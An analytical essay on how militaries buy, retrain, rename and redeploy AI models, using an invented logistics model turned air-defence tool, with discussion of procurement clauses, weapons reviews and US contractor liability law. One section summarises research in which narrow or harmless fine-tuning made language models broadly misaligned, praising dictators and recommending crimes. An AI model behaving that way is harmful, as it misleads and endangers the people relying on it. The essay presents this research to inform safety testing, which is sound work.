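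The argument is strongest when the law is clear and the legislature knows what the armed forces are doing. Warren disputes both conditions, arguing that existing law leaves room for serious violations of civil liberties and for harm to civilians, and that Congress has not received the information it would need to close the gaps. What counts as permitted also depends partly on the department's own directives, so the department can widen the permission by itself. Supporters of the clause can answer that the remedy for a weak law is a better law, and that a company's policy is a poor substitute because it binds only that company's customers. But a better law requires Congress to act, and in April Axios described its work on military AI as stalled.

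The case for letting a maker refuse some uses can rest on its knowledge of the product, without any claim to political authority. The maker of a bridge-laying vehicle can state the heaviest tank its bridge will carry without claiming a say over where the army crosses a river. An AI vendor may know that its model produces false details when its data are poor, or is less accurate with radar records than with text. If the vendor says the model is not reliable enough to select targets, others can test that claim. Hegseth's 30-day target strengthens this argument, because the less time the department has to test a new model, the more it depends on what the vendor already knows.

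This reasoning justifies some limits much better than others. It can support a refusal to supply a model for autonomous weapons while the model makes too many mistakes, though the refusal should lapse if the model improves. It gives little support to a ban on mass surveillance, because a model might do that well. A company can still insist on such a ban, since firms are normally free to decline business, but it has to defend the ban as a judgement about what a government should do to its citizens, not as a description of its product's limits.

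Even a sound safety objection from the vendor weakens over time, because the vendor's knowledge goes out of date once a government retrains the model and tests it in the new role. In the Waybill case, the vendor's objection deserves the most attention before anybody has tested Lookout properly, and less as good test results accumulate.

An any-lawful-use clause overrides safety and political objections alike. The dispute between Anthropic and the department involved both, since one of the company's limits concerned weapons and the other concerned surveillance.

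### Rights to copy, retrain and pass on a model

Even if a contract lets a government use a model for any purpose, the government also needs rights in the software to retrain the model, copy it to another network or give it to a different contractor.

Under DFARS, the government gets only the rights to commercial software that the licence grants, so what it may do with a model depends on the terms it negotiates. Copying the model to a second network may require a wider licence. Retraining requires the right to modify the model, plus access to either the weights or a retraining service run by the vendor. Renaming is usually the easiest change and does not affect who owns the model. A government can call a system what it likes internally unless the licence requires a particular name or credit.

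Passing the model on is often the hardest thing for a government to do under the contract. Suppose the ministry falls out with Lookout's integrator and wants another company to maintain the system. Under an ordinary commercial licence, the ministry may need the vendor's permission to hand over the weights, and the vendor may see the new company as a competitor.

Different DFARS rules apply to software that a company develops for the government and does not sell commercially. There, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid:

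- If the government paid for all the development, it normally gets unlimited rights and may use, change and share the software as it wishes.
- If the company paid for all of it, the government gets restricted rights, which allow its own use but little sharing.
- If both paid, the government gets government-purpose rights. It may modify and copy the software and let other contractors do so for government work, but it may not let them exploit it commercially. These rights normally become unlimited after five years.

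Government-purpose rights would solve the ministry's problem with its integrator. But the government does not get them automatically for a general-purpose model, because the model is normally a commercial product that the vendor developed with its own money. The rights are more likely to cover work that an integrator does on top of the model with government funding. The rules also predate large AI models, and lawyers could disagree about whether a file of weights is a program, a database or something else. None of these rights is much use if the government can reach the model only through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another, because it then has no weights to copy. Google described its arrangement as providing API access to its commercial models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with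 Pentagon*.

Congress may make government-purpose rights more common. In July 2026, the House and Senate versions of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 both included "right-to-repair" provisions, meant to let the armed forces maintain what they buy without depending on the seller. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both versions would make government-purpose rights the default. The Senate version defined the rights more narrowly and did not address how they would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. This omission is serious for AI because the company that made the model is often one of those suppliers. Another House provision, section 803, would work against this expansion of government rights by limiting which government clauses apply to commercial products. Field also lists frameworks for supply chain risk and bans on certain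 sources among the changes lawmakers were pursuing.

In the January memorandum, Hegseth pursued the same goal through technical requirements. He told programme managers to insist on modular designs, with interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its product without the prime contractor's help. This makes it easier to replace a vendor's model but gives the government no right to retrain it.

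### The purchasing rules

GSA wrote three versions of its clause in 2026, each milder toward the vendor than the last. The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also required the contractor to delete the government's custom developments from its own systems when the contract ended. The government would then have kept its fine-tuned version but lost the right to run the underlying model.

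In June, GSA narrowed the sweeping licence, as Crowell & Moring noted, and added protections for trade secrets and for material that contractors already owned. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the change but objected that developers of open-weight models could not meet the duties that the draft passed down to them. A developer that publishes its weights may not know that a contractor has used them. Bruce Andrews, an Nvidia executive quoted by FedScoop, argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause partly deals with the objection by passing duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

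The final version also reduces what the government can claim. Contractors keep the configurations, workflows and scripts they develop for use across several customers, even if they improve them during government work. They also keep general gains in a model's ability, as long as these do not incorporate or reveal government data. Contractors must report any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or performance, but they have seven calendar days to do so, so the notice may arrive after the change. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 per cent of the order's value. The clause is still provisional in that GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking.

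The White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04, of December 2025, addresses how much a buyer knows about a model's behaviour. It implements President Trump's order against what he calls "woke AI". Agencies must require language models to be truthful and politically neutral. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that a supplier that did not develop the model may have to disclose the controls it has added, such as filters, system instructions and fine-tuning. Agencies should treat a supplier's refusal to correct a violation as grounds for ending the contract.

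The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with three templates for its own buyers. One helps officials choose what a supplier must disclose, another provides wording for solicitations, and the third does the same for contracts. According to MeriTalk, officials may require a supplier's acceptable use policy and, for riskier uses, details of training, evaluations and safeguards. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that the model's output appears to break the rules. Compliance is mandatory, though officials may adapt the wording to each purchase.

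Disclosure of this kind could help testers find hidden restrictions. But an integrator can disclose only what the vendor has told it, and the templates allow for this. M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. The duty to disclose may therefore be weakest for the classified systems where an unexpected refusal would do the most damage. The rules concern truth and neutrality, so a model that openly declines a lawful military task does not obviously break them.

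### What AI firms think of defence contracts

The companies' preferences matter because most of them can stay in business without selling to the armed forces. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms of different sizes, then interviewed some of them to find out why they held their views. The questions covered the procurement process, the importance of negotiating intellectual property rights, trust in the department to use AI ethically, and the firms' comfort with lethal uses of their technology.

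Bowne found that AI firms considered the department an attractive customer despite its contracts. They preferred negotiated agreements that are awarded quickly and can be revised as the work develops, and they disliked fixed requirements and rules that have no equivalent in the commercial market. These preferences favour settling intellectual property rights project by project over imposing a standard clause. Bowne recommends more use of "other transactions", agreements that let the department set aside many of the normal procurement rules.

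He did this research for a doctoral thesis while serving in the US armed forces, and finished it almost three years before Hegseth's memorandum. The firms were therefore not reacting to a compulsory any-lawful-use clause, though it is just the sort of fixed term they said they disliked. Eight companies have since agreed to lawful operational use on classified networks, so the standard does not keep every supplier away. But most of those eight are very large, and they may have won concessions elsewhere in their contracts, which the public has not seen. A smaller firm with less bargaining power might refuse.

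## What changes when the government retrains, renames and redeploys the system?

A buyer may have the right to modify a model without knowing how the modified model will behave. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs agencies to "adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies for mission use" and to make sure that the systems they field are robust and controllable. To check that an adapted system meets these requirements, the armed forces need test results for that system, because the vendor's results may no longer apply.

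### Which test results still apply

Test results apply only to the configuration tested, so each change a buyer makes puts some of the vendor's results in doubt. The table uses the Waybill case to show which results are in doubt after each change. "New data" here means material the model reads while in use, not material for retraining.

| Change | Example | Results that need repeating | Results likely to hold |
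|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | An order to reply only with a threat ranking | Refusals, format and accuracy under the old instructions | General knowledge and known weaknesses |
| New data | Radar reports in place of stock lists | Accuracy on the old kind of data | Refusals of plainly forbidden requests |
| New tools | A link that sends drafts to the duty desk | Security tests, and tests that scored answers only as text | Quality of the text itself |
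| Retraining | Further training on past alerts | Everything about the model's behaviour | None without a check |
| Combination with other models | A second model that turns radar signals into written reports | Error rates for the whole system | Each model's results on inputs like those in its tests |
| New setting | A crisis with jamming and decoys | Error rates, response times and the quality of human checking | Results from tests under similar conditions |

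Retraining has the widest effect because the same weights produce all of the model's answers. Redeploying the system in a new setting is the easiest change to overlook because the software stays the same.

The ministry can more safely assume that Lookout shares Waybill's faults than that it shares Waybill's strengths. If the vendor found that Waybill invents details when its data are sparse, the ministry should assume that Lookout does too until tests show otherwise. But the ministry has to test Lookout's reliability even if the vendor found Waybill reliable.

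The ministry made several changes at once when it turned Waybill into Lookout, and testing each change separately would not be enough. For instance, an instruction to flag uncertain reports might work well with the original weights but have little effect after retraining.

### How narrow retraining changes behaviour elsewhere

In 2025 researchers retrained a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. It then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a follow-up paper, reports that the original model gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the fairer estimate, because nobody could have picked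 those 48 questions for their results.

In a control, the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone therefore cannot explain the change, and the way the examples presented it seems to have mattered a great deal. A ministry that checks only the factual content of its training data could miss this kind of problem.

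The 2026 paper traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that the model had before retraining. Blocking this pattern throughout retraining reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that retraining erodes the internal structures that support the model's earlier alignment. Both may be partly right. Blocking the pattern is promising, but it requires access to the model's internals and engineers who know what to look for, and many buyers have neither.

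Flawed code is unusual training material, but harmless material can also make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which a version of Llama 2 became less safe after researchers trained it on school mathematics problems. Among harmless examples, those with lists or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. Radar logs and supply tables look more like those examples than like conversation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety behaviour. Software that screens training data for toxic content would let such examples through.

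*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) notes that researchers have seen safety decline in models adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. One explanation is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training for a new task overwrites what the model learned before.

Retraining does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) examined how medical retraining affected the safety of models that might direct a care robot. It found no significant safety benefit overall. Safety improved consistently in the UltraMedical models but declined in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. In MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size. The paper concludes that developers can preserve safety if they design the retraining to do so, and that they should test safety each time they retrain a model.

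Further training may only partly repair a model that retraining has damaged. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that reads images and text and was retrained on a narrow set of data. In one example, it described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture, and its answer received a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless examples, its new answer scored 55 but was still judgemental and stereotyped. These scores are only a rough guide, because they come from a single example and another language model assigned them.

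None of these experiments involved a military warning system. They mostly counted harmful answers and failures to refuse, so they cannot show that training on radar records would raise Lookout's false-alarm rate. They do give the ministry good reason to test behaviour it never meant to change. The ministry may welcome fewer refusals, but if retraining removes them by accident, it will not know what else retraining has removed. One good safety score afterwards would not rule out such changes, because the 2025 paper on evaluation consistency found that retraining also makes safety test results less consistent.

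### False alarms in the warning system

Suppose Lookout examines 100,000 radar tracks, each representing one moving object, and exactly one of them is a real attack. Lookout has a 99 per cent chance of detecting the attack. Its false alarm rate on harmless tracks was 0.1 per cent before the latest retraining and is 0.5 per cent after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
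| False alarms among 99,999 harmless tracks | About 100 | About 500 |
| Real attacks detected, on average | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1% | About 0.2% |
| Tracks classified correctly | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Staff time at five minutes per alarm | About 8 hours | About 42 hours |

The share of alarms that are real is the number of real alarms divided by the total number of alarms. Before retraining, that is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100), or about 1 per cent. Afterwards, it is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 500), or about 0.2 per cent. Almost all the alarms are false in both cases because harmless tracks far outnumber attacks. Even perfect detection would hardly change the result, since there is only one attack to detect.

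Overall accuracy is misleading here. It falls by less than half a percentage point, yet the commander's staff have five times as many false alarms to check. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999 per cent of the tracks correctly and miss the attack. With about 500 false alarms for each real one, staff may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. In a crisis, a commander could also act on a false alarm because there is no time to check it.

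Waybill's logistics tests contained no radar tracks and no attacks, so nobody could calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from them. It is also unsafe to infer skill at detecting attacks from skill at forecasting fuel use. Units use fuel every day, and planners can correct a poor forecast the next week. Attacks are rare, and the enemy tries to disguise them.

The ministry could easily measure the rise in false alarms before deploying the retrained model. In a test on 10,000 recorded harmless tracks, the old version would raise about 10 false alarms and the new one about 50. The detection rate is harder to measure because the ministry may have few recordings of real attacks. Even if Lookout detected all 100 attacks in a simulated test, its true detection rate could be as low as about 97 per cent, because a system with that rate would detect all 100 about one time in 20 (0.97^100).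 The enemy might also attack in a way that the simulation did not include.

### What a new name hides

A new name leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but can keep people from finding records about it. Suppose the vendor discovers that Waybill confuses times reported in different time zones, and warns the customers on its list. An air-defence officer who searches the ministry's records for "Lookout", the ministry's name for Waybill, finds no warning. If the fault has survived retraining, Lookout may give the wrong location for an aircraft at a given time. Similarly, if an operator notices the fault and files it under "Lookout", other organisations that use Waybill may never hear of it.

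Renaming can also make one model look like two. The ministry might buy a second warning product to check Lookout, unaware that both were built from the same base model. If both systems then made the same mistake and reported an attack, the commander might take the second report as independent confirmation of the first.

Keeping the old name after retraining can cause the opposite error, because the old approval then seems to cover the new weights. To avoid both errors, the ministry needs a record that links each name to its base model, version, later training and any open warnings. A court would need the same history to decide whether the vendor or whoever modified the system was responsible for a fault.

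Published accounts of ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot, show how quickly this history can become unclear. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The journalists identified the base model as Llama 2 13B, which Meta released with open weights. SiliconANGLE (2024), which relied on the Reuters report, called it Llama 13B. China Brief's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* also names Llama-13B and says it is based on Llama 2, but cites the February 2023 paper in which Meta introduced the first Llama. These accounts cannot all be right, so anyone looking up ChatBIT's inherited faults would first have to find out which model it came from.

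The researchers trained ChatBIT on 100,000 military conversation records, according to The Decoder. China Brief reports that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on two standard measures of translation and summary quality. It also gave a better answer to a question about the US Army Research Laboratory. These results suggest the retraining helped with the intended task, but they do not show whether ChatBIT kept Llama's safety behaviour or how often it would invent information in an intelligence report.

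Other Chinese defence researchers have adapted Llama for different work. A team at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming strategies in a simulation, and reported that reward scores rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at an institute under the arms maker NORINCO have explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in training exercises. These projects are research and demonstrations, and are not evidence that the PLA relies on these systems in operations.

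Meta called the PLA's use of its Llama model "unauthorised". SiliconANGLE reported that Llama's licence excluded military applications, but Meta had no practical way to withdraw weights that the researchers already held. Defense Llama, Scale AI's version for the Pentagon, came from the same model family. If the licence excluded military use, Scale AI would have needed Meta's permission. A permitted adaptation needs as much retesting as an unauthorised one, though Scale AI could ask Meta for help with a fault.

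### Testing and approval under Directive 3000.09

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets the U.S. Department of Defense's main rules for autonomy in weapons, requires suitable testing of any change made after a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, to make sure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests.

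Many autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if any of the following "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, enough to fall outside that approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
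- the environments in which it will operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that its users expect from an enemy

The directive does not specify how large a difference is substantial. Its text does not rule out the argument that retraining alters a model's weights but leaves its algorithm alone, though this is a weak argument for a neural network, because the weights determine what it does. Outsiders cannot easily find out how officials interpret the rule. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department had repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process.

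An American version of Lookout might avoid senior review altogether. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a separate warning tool could fall outside it. If the tool pointed out targets to a missile battery's crew, it would probably count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The testing rules would then apply, but the senior review would not, as long as a person selected each target. If engineers later let the battery fire according to Lookout's ranking while an operator supervised, the battery would become an autonomous weapon. But the directive exempts some supervised weapons from the review, including those that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks by selecting objects such as missiles. A model that began by planning fuel deliveries could therefore end up choosing targets without a senior review, although the rules on testing and legal review would still apply to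 the weapon.

The directive requires commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval. If a modification would take a weapon outside the exemptions, it must first go through senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver provision does not mention the separate section on testing, so commanders should not assume that a waiver covers testing too.

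These rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon was still working on the revision after UN talks in Geneva that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which drew on the Washington Post. So the 2023 version still appears to be in force. In a letter to Hegseth in June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

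Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft of the defence authorisation bill would write the current review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be more useful if it recorded the base model as well as the product's name. The draft also gives testing duties to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The office already directs the retesting of modified weapons under the 2023 directive, and with far fewer staff it might struggle to keep up with models that change every few months.

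The department has already limited repeat reviews of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memorandum that tells officials to reuse earlier approvals and test results. According to the department's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This is sensible for identical equipment on a second base. Retraining ought to count as a new configuration, but an official could treat it as a routine update that creates no new risk. Nobody can know whether it creates one without testing the retrained model. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently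 unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that Hegseth had reissued the guidance, so some of the wording may have changed.

### Legal review of new and modified weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies only to states that have joined the protocol. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt a "new weapon, means or method of warfare," they must check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. The directive expressly covers the "modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as well as their purchase.

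Article 36 does not mention modification, so a state could claim that a retrained weapon is still the one its lawyers approved. The claim is reasonable if engineers have only corrected a display. It is much less reasonable if retraining has changed which objects the weapon attacks or how well it tells soldiers from civilians, because the original legal opinion would have relied on evidence about a system that behaved differently.

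Sometimes the software alone determines what kind of weapon lawyers have to review. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* notes that two drones can have the same airframe, camera and computer even if an operator chooses the target for one and the other chooses its own. In the July 2026 attack it describes, investigators learned from the drone's unencrypted computer what its makers had trained it to hit. The article also reports that an American uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight. Lawyers who reviewed the jet with one program would have learned little about how it behaves with the other.

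The ministry bought Lookout as planning software, so its lawyers probably had no reason to conduct a weapons review at the time. After the redeployment, they would have to decide whether a system that ranks threats but cannot fire is a "means or method of warfare". A narrow reading would exempt Lookout because a human still makes the decision, while a broader one would include it because its rankings influence which aircraft the commander treats as hostile. The question is easiest to deal with before the ministry connects Lookout to the air-defence system, but the lawyers can raise it then only if the engineers tell them about the new use.

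## Who pays under United States law when the system does harm?

Suppose that the ministry in the invented case is the US defense department, and that Lookout passed a legal review before it was used. During the crisis, Lookout ranks a returning American transport aircraft as the most urgent threat. The commander orders a missile crew to fire, and everyone on the aircraft dies. If the families sued the government, they would almost certainly fail, even though the department retrained the model, chose its new use and gave the order. Their lawyers would look for a company to sue instead.

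### Why injured people sue the supplier

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many injuries that federal employees cause through negligence, but it has exceptions. The discretionary function exception protects decisions that involve official judgement, such as which helicopter design to buy. The combatant activities exception excludes claims arising from the armed forces' combatant activities in time of war. Another excludes claims arising in a foreign country.

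Members of the armed forces cannot sue the government under the Act for injuries that arise from their military service, as the Supreme Court held in Feres v. United States (1950). The same rule bars their families' claims over a service-related death. Military benefits are available without proof of fault, but they do not replace the damages that a jury might award. Feres would bar the claims over the transport aircraft even if a court decided that the crisis was not yet a "time of war".

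These rules protect the government but do not automatically extend to its suppliers. The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a decision about a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, confirmed that the combatant activities exception does not itself apply to suits against contractors. Justice Samuel Alito explained in dissent that under South Carolina law the military and a contractor could each be responsible for the whole of an injury. Because the military is immune, the contractor might owe all the compensatory damages. Under such a rule, a vendor that shared responsibility for $10 million in losses to the families could owe the full amount even if the department was mostly at fault. Some other states limit what a partly responsible defendant has to pay.

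### The three conditions of the contractor defence

A supplier's main protection is the government contractor defence, which comes from the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer under state law, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required a hatch that opened outwards. Nobody can sue the government for choosing a helicopter design. If a jury could make the manufacturer pay for building that design, state law would interfere with the same choice. The Court therefore held that federal law overrides a state-law claim about the design of military equipment if three conditions hold:

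- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

If a supplier fails on one condition, the claim goes ahead under state law. To win, the families still have to prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the deaths.

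Approval of precise specifications is probably the hardest condition for an AI vendor to meet. The Supreme Court noted in Hencely that the defence generally does not cover a stock model, which is a product the government buys as the maker already sells it. A general-purpose AI model licensed on commercial terms looks very much like a stock model. The defence also generally fails if the specifications did not mention the feature that caused the harm. In Boyle's example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies how much cooling it wants but not how to build the unit. The maker can then fulfil the contract and include a safety feature that state law requires, so state law still applies.

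A contract for an AI model will probably resemble the one for the air conditioner. It can require a certain accuracy or response time, but nobody can write down how the model should answer every request. Most of the model's behaviour comes from the vendor's training and is not described in the contract.

A vendor could answer that the department tested and approved the finished model. This argument is reasonable for behaviour that the tests covered but weak for anything else, because an official who approves a model without being able to see how it works has not made a decision about everything in it. The government's own lawyers have told a court that nobody can inspect a large model as an army inspects a rifle.

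Some parts of an AI system could still meet the condition. For example, officers might set Lookout's alarm threshold, the score at which a radar track triggers an alarm, after seeing how many false alarms and missed attacks to expect at each setting. Their decision would be precise and deliberate, much like the choice of a hatch. A system instruction that officials approved word for word might also qualify.

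Conformity can be disputed even when the specification is a number, because a model can meet the number and still have a serious fault. Suppose the contract allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 100 false alarms among 99,999 harmless tracks. If 50 of those tracks were transport aircraft of one type, Lookout could raise a false alarm for all of them and use only half its allowance. The vendor would argue that the government had accepted this many errors. The families could reply that it had accepted occasional mistakes, not a system that always mistook one type of friendly aircraft for an enemy. The families' reply seems better, because no official knew about the pattern or decided to tolerate it.

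The duty to warn covers only dangers that the supplier knew about, so a vendor that had never tested its model on sparse data would have nothing to disclose. The condition seems to reward ignorance, but only partly, because the vendor would still have to meet the other conditions. If it failed to, a state court could treat the lack of testing as negligence. Warnings can also be too vague to be useful. Most vendors tell customers that a model can make mistakes, but an officer who reads this does not learn that the model invents details when radar data are sparse.

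### The decision in Hencely v. Fluor

Some federal appeals courts had given contractors in war zones much broader protection than Boyle did. The Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three on 22 April 2026.

The case began at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor. The military's "Afghan First" programme required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The military had screened Nayeb, learned that he had been involved with the Taliban and approved him anyway. Base rules required Fluor to escort him everywhere except at his place of work.

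According to the army's investigation, Fluor let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to build a bomb. The company relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him off the base after his shifts. On Veterans Day in 2016, Nayeb went undetected for nearly an hour and walked towards a crowd at a running race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb set off the bomb, killing five people and wounding 17, including Hencely, who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The army concluded that Fluor's complacency and poor supervision were the main contributing factor.

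Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld a judgment for the company under a doctrine called battlefield preemption. The court held that federal law blocked state-law claims against a contractor in wartime if the contractor was integrated into combatant activities and the military kept command. It applied the doctrine even though Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the military's instructions.

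Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, found no basis for this rule in the Constitution, any federal statute or Boyle. He explained that Boyle protects a contractor that merely carried out a government decision. The government had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had neither ordered nor authorised the company to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas read Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co. (1940) the same way. The contractor in that case built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders and washed away part of a neighbour's land, but it was not liable because it had done exactly what the government requested.

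The majority accepted, for the sake of argument, that the federal interest in combat could sometimes override state law. Even then, the disputed act would have to be one that "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". Congress can give contractors more protection, as it has for those that carry out atomic weapons tests. The ruling sent the case back to the lower courts, where Hencely still has to prove his claims against Fluor.

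Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, and that state juries should not judge security arrangements on a base in an active war zone. Fluor planned to blame the military, which would not be in court to defend itself, a tactic lawyers call the "empty chair". A jury might then have to decide whether officers had been wrong to let Nayeb onto the base. The parties could demand secret documents and question commanders under oath. Contractors might also hesitate over a military order while they considered how a jury would judge it years later.

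Alito added that the court might have to apply Afghan law, since South Carolina normally uses the law of the place where an injury occurred. The majority was less worried, because American courts have long decided cases under foreign law and both sides in this case had relied on South Carolina law.

The empty-chair problem would be worse in a case about Lookout. The vendor's obvious defence would be that the department retrained the model, tested it badly and relied on its output when it fired, and much of the evidence would be classified. But Alito's solution would also block state-law claims against a contractor that ignored the military's own safety rules. That contractor was not carrying out the military's decisions, so it is hard to see why protecting those decisions requires protecting it. Alito left open whether Hencely could have brought a claim under federal law instead.

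### From a service to a product

The decision may not fully apply to a company that sells a product. Thomas pointed out that Boyle concerned a contract to supply equipment, whereas Fluor had a contract to perform work. Boyle's three conditions therefore still apply to a claim about the design of a model that a vendor delivered. Hencely's claim also rested on allegations that Fluor had disobeyed instructions. A vendor may have obeyed every instruction and still have supplied a faulty model. If the contract never mentioned the fault, the vendor would not necessarily have a better defence than Fluor.

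Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*, an alert from a law firm that advises contractors, argues that the majority misread Boyle. The majority described the defence as protecting a contractor that the government had "directed" to do the thing at issue. The firm says that under Boyle it can be enough that officials reviewed and approved a reasonably precise proposal. This matters for AI because the vendor usually proposes the design. Few vendors will have a defence if courts require direction, but if approval is enough, a vendor could have one where officials understood the proposal and accepted its risks. The firm's clients would benefit from its reading, but the majority opinion gives that reading some support, because it restated Boyle's conditions with the word "approved" and did not overrule them.

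A vendor-run service such as OpenAI's is harder to classify because the model is something like a product, but the vendor also keeps updating the filters and maintaining the system. Courts have disagreed for years about how far Boyle extends, and its application to services is still in dispute. According to *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*, the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have applied it to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit has generally limited it to military equipment.

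The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that Hencely also displaced similar tests in the D.C. and Third Circuits. It suggests that Congress could restore the wider protection by statute or limit protection to contractors that followed specific government commands. The narrower option would help a contractor that builds to a detailed design, but it would do little for an AI vendor with broad discretion over training.

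### Four ways the aircraft could have been lost

The families would have a stronger case if they based it on a flaw in the model rather than on the order to fire, because the order was plainly the military's own decision. Their chances against the vendor would then depend on where the flaw came from and what the vendor knew about it.

A fault already in Waybill at delivery would put the vendor at considerable risk of liability. Suppose Waybill's confusion over time zones survived retraining and led Lookout to get the transport aircraft's position wrong. The specifications for logistics software did not mention time zones, so Boyle would probably not protect the vendor. The vendor could still argue under state law that it had sold planning software, where this fault might delay a fuel truck, and had no reason to expect its use in air defence. That argument is reasonable but could fail, since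 armed forces are known to reuse general-purpose models.

The vendor and the department should both keep a copy of the delivered weights. If the original Waybill makes the same mistake when given the same reports, the fault was probably present at delivery. If it does not, the retraining or another change the department made is the more likely cause.

If the department's retraining created the fault, the vendor may not need a federal defence. State product liability law generally makes a manufacturer responsible for defects that existed when the product left its control. Suppose the transport aircraft was one of the extra false alarms that retraining caused. The families could argue that the vendor should have warned the department that retraining can change behaviour in unexpected ways. But researchers have published ample evidence of this, which was as available to the department as to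 the vendor. The families would probably recover nothing from the vendor, and Feres would stop them from suing the department, so they would have only military benefits.

An integrator that did the retraining would be in a different position from the vendor. If it used the data and methods the department ordered, it could rely on Yearsley. If it skipped a test its contract required, its position would be much more like Fluor's.

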